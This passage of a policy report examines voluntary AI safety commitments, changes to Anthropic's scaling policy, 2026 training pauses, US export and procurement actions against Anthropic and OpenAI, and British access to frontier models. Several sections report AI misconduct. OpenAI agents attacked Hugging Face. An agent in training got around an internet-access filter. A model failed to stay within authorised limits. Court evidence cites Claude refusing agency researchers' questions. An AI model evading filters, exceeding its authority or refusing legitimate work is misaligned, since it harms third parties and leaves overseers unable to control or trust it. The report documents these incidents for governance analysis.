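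Vague wording made other promises easy to keep. The companies agreed to "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, with no measure of success. The researchers credited any constructive step, even if the company acted against the promise elsewhere. They gave Meta the point on children for working with child-protection groups, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average of 53 per cent therefore combines scores that are probably too high on the vague promises and may be too low on the secret ones.

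The companies' own accounts don't establish whether they kept their promises. Meta claimed to have shared information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this as public reporting instead. Salesforce cited its bounty programme for security flaws but didn't say whether the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic went further than most by publishing a page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments.

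Even a high score shows only that a company has a process. OpenAI was one of two companies to earn the point for red-teaming that covered every danger named in the 2023 text, including the effects of models using tools and interacting with other systems. Eighteen months after the scoring ended, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Those agents ran on later models, so the score wasn't wrong at the time, but it would have been a poor predictor of the attack.

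### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The British government had already seen mixed results from a promise of testing access. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had not yet given AISI that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. AISI has tested many models since then, so developers did eventually provide at least some of the access.

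The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 were more precise than the White House commitments. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, xAI and Zhipu of China. Rishi Sunak said in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, that the commitments would ensure transparency and accountability.

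Each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. According to the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company chose them. It also had to describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds and what the company would do if the safeguards failed. In the extreme case, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

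Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published something by a fixed date, and the deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. A copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from March 2025, a month after the deadline, lists at least eleven. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the first days of February. METR's later list divides the sixteen original signatories as follows.

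| What the company had published | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practice), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Four more companies joined the commitments after Seoul. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had published frameworks, while METR listed the Chinese developers 01.AI and Minimax among those that had not. The companies that failed to publish frameworks were mostly outside the United States, and no government punished them.

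Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said nine days after the deadline that most signatories had not fully kept the promise. The group named Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, and Mistral, which had not.

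METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) supports part of that complaint. It found that nine of the twelve existing frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. Cohere's had none of these. The Seoul text allowed companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk, so a framework without capability thresholds doesn't necessarily break the promise. But it is hard to see how a company that sets no conditions for halting release or development has explained when it would stop.

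The wording can also leave a company so much freedom that nobody could easily show it had broken its promise. xAI described the thresholds and procedures in its framework as ones it "may utilize". Amazon promised that its developers would apply "appropriate safeguards" if a model crossed a critical threshold.

Disputes about individual models have involved similar gaps. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, the document that reports safety tests, until some weeks later. That August, Time reported, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The parliamentarians had a good argument based on the promise's purpose, but their argument from its wording was weaker because the Seoul text told companies to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits without setting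 a deadline or minimum length.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Even if every company had kept every promise, a leader would still need to know whether the promises had changed anything, and nobody can observe what the companies would have done without them. Lyon raised this problem about pollution in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. A company that cuts waste may be doing so to lower its costs, in which case the government gets credit for something the company would have done for profit.

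Much of what developers promised also serves their commercial interests. Customers want a model that is hard to trick, and investors want the weights protected from theft. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI adopted its own that year, so the Seoul summit, which came later, can't have caused either.

Comparing companies doesn't isolate the effect of signing either. The six highest scorers on the White House promises were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that the Accord's signatories now use to deal with the task force. They are also among the richest developers and have the most staff to write safety documents. Wang and colleagues suspect that early signatories did better because their business practices already fitted the promises. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what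 they changed because of it. Such reports would help, although companies have a reason to exaggerate their reforms.

The frameworks published just before the Paris summit are better evidence that a promise had an effect. Six companies that had gone years without a published framework each released one within days of each other, just before a deadline they had agreed with two governments. Without the deadline, some might have done so eventually, but probably not all within about a week. A leader who wants a document by a certain date seems able to get one from most of the big developers. Getting a company to give up revenue is much harder, and the evidence on that comes mainly from 2026.

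### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of its kind and, for a time, the most demanding. The original version set capability levels in advance, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, and matched each to a set of safeguards. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* explains that if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards, Anthropic had to pause or delay training more advanced models.

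On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that requirement. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other developers do from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says of the stricter safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic will follow them if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

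Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, including that tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for the most capable models. The think tank RAND has said that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

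The third reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would give it the evidence to persuade governments to act, but it faced what it called "an anti-regulatory political climate". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

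Anthropic relaxed its promise as a federal law became less likely, which fits the model of self-regulation. But its explanation is nearly the reverse of the model's. Anthropic says it wanted its policy to encourage regulation, and changed the policy partly because regulation didn't arrive. An outsider can't easily tell these motives apart, because both would lead a company to weaken its promise at the same time.

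Whether Anthropic broke its word to a government depends on how one reads the Seoul text. The company promised Britain and South Korea that it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds, and it attached no condition about competitors. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed if they explained why in public, which Anthropic did at length. But that clause seems intended to allow for better methods of managing risk, not for responses to competition.

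Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had stated there that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also accepted that people had easily formed the impression that Anthropic was committing to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and that the company was responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far the company had broken its promises.

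Anthropic restructured its policy and dropped the pledge before its models reached the levels at which the pledge would have become hard to keep. By its own account, the situation it feared, in which it stopped while less careful companies carried on, "has not yet arisen". Dropping the pledge was more honest than keeping it and quietly ignoring it, but a leader who had relied on it for protection against the most dangerous models would have lost that protection just before it was needed.

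The old policy did change some things while it lasted. To comply with it, Anthropic built filters that block questions about chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards for relevant models. The company says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks. The claims of influence are Anthropic's own, but the sequence of events is public.

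Under its newer policy, Anthropic publishes more information but makes weaker promises. It now publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months and sets public goals that it will grade itself against, though it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". It can also rewrite the policy at any time. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions between February and July 2026, compared with four in the previous two and a half years.

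### The pauses of 2026

Six months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic paused some of its training. By the end of August it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier exercises in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It announced this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. No law required the pause, which lasted several weeks.

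OpenAI paused more of its work. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, Reuters reported. On 18 August it announced that it had suspended for two weeks reinforcement learning intended for products. It delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August.

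In September an OpenAI agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident additional safeguards were in place, according to the Associated Press. A few days later Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

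These decisions are the best evidence that developers sometimes make sacrifices for safety. The August pause also matches OpenAI's earlier written promise. Its safety framework requires safeguards for a model with "critical" abilities during development as well as before release. OpenAI applied that rule while still unsure whether Astra had such abilities. The Accord can't explain any of these pauses, because the companies signed it only on 29 September.

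However, OpenAI would have had good reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra even if it had never promised anything. Its own agents had already attacked another company, and another escape could have brought lawsuits or led customers to leave. An agent that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, so the decision may have been ordinary commercial caution. The earlier safeguards had failed in July despite the framework.

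Anthropic's conduct also shows why it is hard to predict behaviour from promises. It paused in August although no pledge required it to, and later delayed its next model. Its decisions seem to have depended more on what happened in its laboratories and how frightened its managers were than on the text of its policy.

Both companies also paused when the threat of regulation was unusually strong. A Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack began in September, when the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry. Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts more restraint in such a period, but so does the simpler explanation that the attack alarmed the companies. A year with less political pressure would distinguish the two explanations better, because the technical danger would remain. The Accord's first deadlines fall at the end of December and January, while Congress is preparing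 to debate AI bills, so even a company that cared only about avoiding a law would have good reason to meet them.

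## How the United States government controls access to American models

Unlike Andy Burnham, who can ask a developer about its newest model, the American government can stop the developer from selling it. The Trump administration did this to Anthropic in June 2026. Later that month it persuaded OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 from most customers for almost two weeks. It had already cut Anthropic out of most military work in a dispute over how the armed forces could use the company's models.

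### Why a government might want this power

Some models can find flaws in important software that people have overlooked for years. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that this ability led to fears of criminal or hostile use. Anthropic shared those fears, and in April it gave its Mythos model only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread. Developers and officials therefore both accept that some models should reach defenders first, and mainly disagree about who should decide.

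Officials may know things a company doesn't. Anthropic can see what its customers ask its models to do, but an intelligence agency might know that a foreign government is buying accounts through front companies, or preparing to attack the kind of software a new model is good at breaking. Officials might be unable to share this without exposing how they learned it. A company also has a commercial reason to conclude that the danger is small.

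Delaying access to a model offers limited protection. A small hospital may take months to install a security update, and a foreign rival may build a similar model in the meantime. The case for a short delay, during which defenders fix known weaknesses, is therefore stronger than the case for an open-ended one. To accept either case, the public must trust officials whose evidence is secret.

### The order of 2 June

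Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. On 2 June he signed a narrower version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

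The order introduced the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that officials set using classified tests. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Because the definition is based only on hacking ability, it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

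The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can do the following:

1. Ask the government, while a model is still in development, whether it is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

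In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. Some summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, instead describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

The order doesn't define a trusted partner either. Early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and the order elsewhere mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that need better security tools. A partner could presumably be anything from a large cybersecurity company to a water supplier. The choice matters commercially because a security company that gets a model a month before its competitors can sell a better service. The order includes no criteria for choosing partners and no way for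 excluded companies to appeal.

Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. In a social media post, the White House said that overseeing models would be "government overreach". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it creates extensive government processes, including the NSA's tests and a review period managed by the government. The promise not to require licences limited only what officials could do under that section. Departments kept the powers they already had under other laws.

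### What the White House left unpublished

Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. The White House then invited companies to a briefing, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, even though officials were supposed to design the framework with developers. The framework may have changed little in practice, since Semafor expected it to match the testing already under way.

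The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It also withheld the measures that testers would use. CBS News found in September that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Outsiders know that GPT-6 Astra went through the process because Sam Altman said so, calling the process "productive".

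There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses the government worries about. But these reasons don't apply to the rules on how long a review lasts, who can become a trusted partner, or what happens to a company that declines. A smaller developer that wasn't at the briefing would have to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to take part.

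### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed his order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Companies that sell software online rarely know their customers' citizenship, and Anthropic probably could not have checked everyone's in one evening. Its older models stayed available.

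The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it required Anthropic to get a licence before any export of the two models. Export rules normally list the technologies that need a licence, and the list applies to every company. With an is-informed letter, the department can instead notify one company that a particular product now needs a licence, without consulting the public first. In 2022 the department used such a letter to restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. The law also treats showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is why the order affected Anthropic's staff.

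Companies have few quick ways to challenge such a letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from ordinary court review of agency action, although a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution.

The law firm Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them. The United States restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s, and the Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 covering the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration dropped that rule before companies had to comply.

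#### What each side said

Officials worried about a weakness in the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable 5 for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In his letter, Lutnick cited national security but gave no specific reason, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, which cited Wired.

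Nobody outside the talks can tell whether the weakness was serious enough to justify the order. But a ban based on nationality was a poor remedy for a faulty safeguard. It would have let an American criminal keep using the models while barring a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who might have helped fix them. Lutnick may have chosen export law mainly because it let him act the same day. Foreign intelligence services are also among the users officials fear most.

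#### How Anthropic got its models back

Talks in Washington initially ended without a deal. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 after his department's Bureau of Industry and Security decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The German broadcaster DW describes the approved organisations as a small number of American cybersecurity companies.

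Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. He wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. His letter named three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look actively for security risks and deal with them;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models;
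- report malicious activity involving the models to the government.

The department kept the right to require licences again if Anthropic failed to meet these obligations or if circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The second condition is outside Anthropic's control, so the company could meet every obligation and still lose access to its foreign customers.

The second promise is probably the most valuable to the government. It is open-ended and covers every future Anthropic model, though the dispute that led to it was over a fault in one product. Unlike the Accord, Anthropic's June promises are backed by a penalty, which the government has already shown it is willing to use.

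When Lutnick lifted the order, he cited a new Bureau of Industry and Security assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. Without seeing that assessment, the public can't tell whether Anthropic made the models safer by fixing the weakness, officials decided the weakness mattered less than they had thought, or the promises of cooperation were enough.

### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

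Two White House bodies, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

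OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and said publicly that the government had requested it. It sent officials a list of proposed customers and received feedback, but its executives told WIRED that they couldn't share details of how the White House approved customers (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). OpenAI started releasing Sol, the most capable version, to the public on 9 July, after the administration agreed.

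The government had a plausible reason for asking, since OpenAI itself said Sol's biggest improvements were in finding and exploiting software flaws. The company accepted the delay as the best route to a wide release within weeks but objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", according to Fortune (2026). It wanted a repeatable procedure it could plan around.

OpenAI was legally free to refuse. But it made its decision while Anthropic's two best models were under an export order, and it could reasonably expect a refusal to lead to something worse than a two-week delay. No public evidence shows that fear of an order was the deciding factor, and OpenAI may have agreed with the officials. Courts have set some limits on informal government pressure, but these help a company only if it is willing to sue.

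On 26 June, OpenAI and Anthropic were each supplying their strongest model only to customers the government had approved. Officials had not yet finished the framework meant to govern these approvals. Less than four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any plan for government preclearance.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Commerce officials thought Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, thought its restrictions were too strict.

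American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all limits on how the armed forces could use Claude and to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. These facts, which neither side disputed, come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

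Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that kill without human control. He also said that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not protect Americans much from them.

The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, decides how to fight wars. This is a strong argument from legitimacy, but a supplier can normally refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the customer can then buy from someone else. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another company.

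Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its limits, which existed only in the contract, and it couldn't see how the Pentagon was using the model. The military's version of Claude had a monitoring system that scored the risk of requests, but it couldn't block them, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. The model might still refuse a request because of its training, which was the risk the Pentagon later stressed in court.

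#### The ultimatum

Starting in December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed each other draft contract language. In January, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

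Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon and its partners from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then told the Pentagon to bar its contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with the company, and gave Anthropic six months to hand over its work, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

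A supply-chain-risk designation lets a department bar a supplier's products from its own systems and from what its contractors sell it. It is meant to guard against dangers such as spying and sabotage. The government normally uses the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

#### Two laws and two rulings

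Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
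| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |

Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access a model after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't inspect. Officials also kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, telling the company "we are very close here". Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but in her view it could not punish one for its opinions.

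The judges in Washington asked the narrower question of whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence they relied on. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority thought that fear was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought this law also required hostile intent.

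The first piece of evidence probably refers to a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If so, it looks weak, because Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic worked promptly to resolve the problem. The second piece is more relevant, since a commander might reasonably avoid a supplier that objects to a planned operation.

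The ruling could affect many developers other than Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every commercial AI developer trains its models, and nearly all update them. Seventeen former national security officials, from administrations of both parties, told the court in October that developers could not promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the group includes Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence.

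#### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request was still pending later that month. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision.

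For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic's models were "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the department didn't use them for "war activities". But CNBC reported that, after the talks collapsed, the military had used them to support operations in the Iran war. Officials have also discussed using Mythos for sensitive work.

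### When one side can cut off the other

The government got an agreement from Anthropic in 18 days in June, but the Pentagon's designation has failed to change the company's terms in nine months. One reason is that the export order took Anthropic's best models from all its customers, while the designation affected mainly its defence business. Another is that Commerce wanted cooperation on security, which Anthropic says it favours anyway, whereas the Pentagon wanted the company to give up limits it considered part of its reason for existing.

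Anthropic told the appeals court that defying the Pentagon could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* notes that more members of the public started using Claude after the dispute began. In November, investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion. A smaller developer that relied on government contracts might have had to accept Hegseth's terms.

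The Pentagon could also do without its supplier. By 1 May it had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that other companies had never raised such concerns. Competition weakens limits on military use, as it weakens promises about safety, because a developer's refusal has less effect on what the armed forces do if its competitors will accept the work.

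Cutting off a model hurts the government too. In June the order also took Mythos 5 away from American cybersecurity companies, the users that officials most wanted to have it, and they were the first to get it back. The harm to both sides grows each week, which may help explain why they settled so quickly. An implicit threat that the government never carries out does it much less harm, and such a threat may have led OpenAI to agree to delay GPT-5.6.

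According to the Wilson Center, the June order followed warnings from Anthropic's own partners. If reporting a weakness can lead to a shutdown, companies and their partners have a reason to report less or to play down what they find. The government could reduce that risk by promising developers time to fix any fault they report honestly, and imposing a ban only if they fail to fix it. Lutnick's letter requires Anthropic to report malicious activity, but its reported terms include no such protection.

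### Who made the decisions

Trump personally made the broadest decisions. Ministers and White House staff handled the cases involving particular models.

| Decision | Who made or announced it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| To adopt a voluntary testing framework | Trump | Executive order |
| To stop federal agencies using Anthropic | Trump | Social media post |
| To designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Hegseth | Determinations under two laws |
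| To restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lift the restriction | Lutnick | Letters to Anthropic |
| To ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices | Informal request |
| To decide which models are covered | Director of the NSA | Classified tests |

The public record does not show whether Trump asked for the June export order or only allowed it. He had a chance to discuss it five days later, when he and Lutnick attended the same lunch as Amodei in Évian.

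Industry leaders seem to have had the most influence when they could reach Trump directly. The broader version of his order was dropped after a few telephone calls. Amodei spent three months exchanging detailed drafts with Michael, but Trump ended the argument with a post before the deadline. The seventeen former officials make a related complaint that Hegseth announced the result of his determination four days before he formally issued it.

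Specialists had a larger role in the June cases. Lutnick's department relied on its export bureau to assess the risk, and the NSA will apply a technical threshold to future models. Specialists' involvement makes a decision easier to defend, but officials could still use secret tests to justify a choice they had made for other reasons.

A developer also can't settle its position with the government as a whole, because an agreement with one secretary doesn't bind another, and Trump can overrule either. On 30 June Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's cooperation on its most powerful models, while Hegseth's department was arguing in two courts that the military couldn't trust the company.

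## Can other governments rely on access to American models?

When the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, it also cut off people who defend computer networks for America's partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said the order had unsettled similar institutes elsewhere. Yoo (2026) reported in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that delegates at a meeting in Seoul called for earlier access to relevant American government information before any similar action.

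### Why governments want access to models they did not build

People in middle powers bear many of the risks of American models. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. A government without a strong model can't use one to look for such flaws in its own systems, so it has to wait for a warning and hope that no attacker finds them first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

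Foreign testers can also add expertise. A good reason for the UK to test models that the US also tests is that its AISI is larger than CAISI, the American counterpart, and doesn't answer to the White House. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that companies' safety research follows no common standard, and that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. American officials have such knowledge too, so this argument doesn't explain why a second government should test the same model.

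Countries that build American models into hospitals or power grids also risk losing access to them. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argues that Washington has now shown it can withdraw a model from service, just as such models are becoming important for attacking and defending networks. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called this a question of "democratic power" as well as security. He said that if the British state can't control a technology the country depends on, the people it represents can't either (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

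The Trump administration says that the developers are American and that it wants to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners. This makes some sense, because testers often receive a model with its safeguards reduced, and every extra laboratory with access gives foreign spies another way to reach it. But an attacker can use a flaw in PHP against a hospital in Leeds as easily as against one in Ohio, so protecting American systems first leaves other countries' systems exposed for longer.

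### Britain's agreements with developers

Companies gave British officials access before AISI existed. A week before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, Rishi Sunak said that developers had already trusted Britain with "privileged access to their models" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them.

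AISI's access still depends on companies' goodwill. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and only legislation could give it that power, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also signed memoranda with the British government. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced Anthropic's in February 2025. The government's new Sovereign AI unit had arranged it, and the two sides agreed to pursue both AI's opportunities and its responsible development, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. The science and technology department published Anthropic's promise to keep working closely with AISI on evaluating AI capabilities (DSIT, 2025).

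OpenAI's memorandum followed in July 2025. It covers the use of OpenAI's models in public services, investment in data centres and sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute (AISI). Google DeepMind agreed a wider partnership with the government that December, and a separate research memorandum with AISI.

None of these memoranda could oblige a company to disobey its own government. Because they combine testing with investment and public services, they also give Britain more to lose in a dispute. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised a new British biosecurity laboratory free use of their models, worth up to £200 million, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). The government is spending £100 million on the laboratory. Matt Clifford, who used to advise the prime minister on AI, welcomed it on Anthropic's behalf. AISI tests both companies'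 models, and ministers who receive a worrying result will know that the companies could withdraw their help.

Outsiders usually can't check whether companies keep to the arrangements. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

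### The September restriction and the October reversal

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

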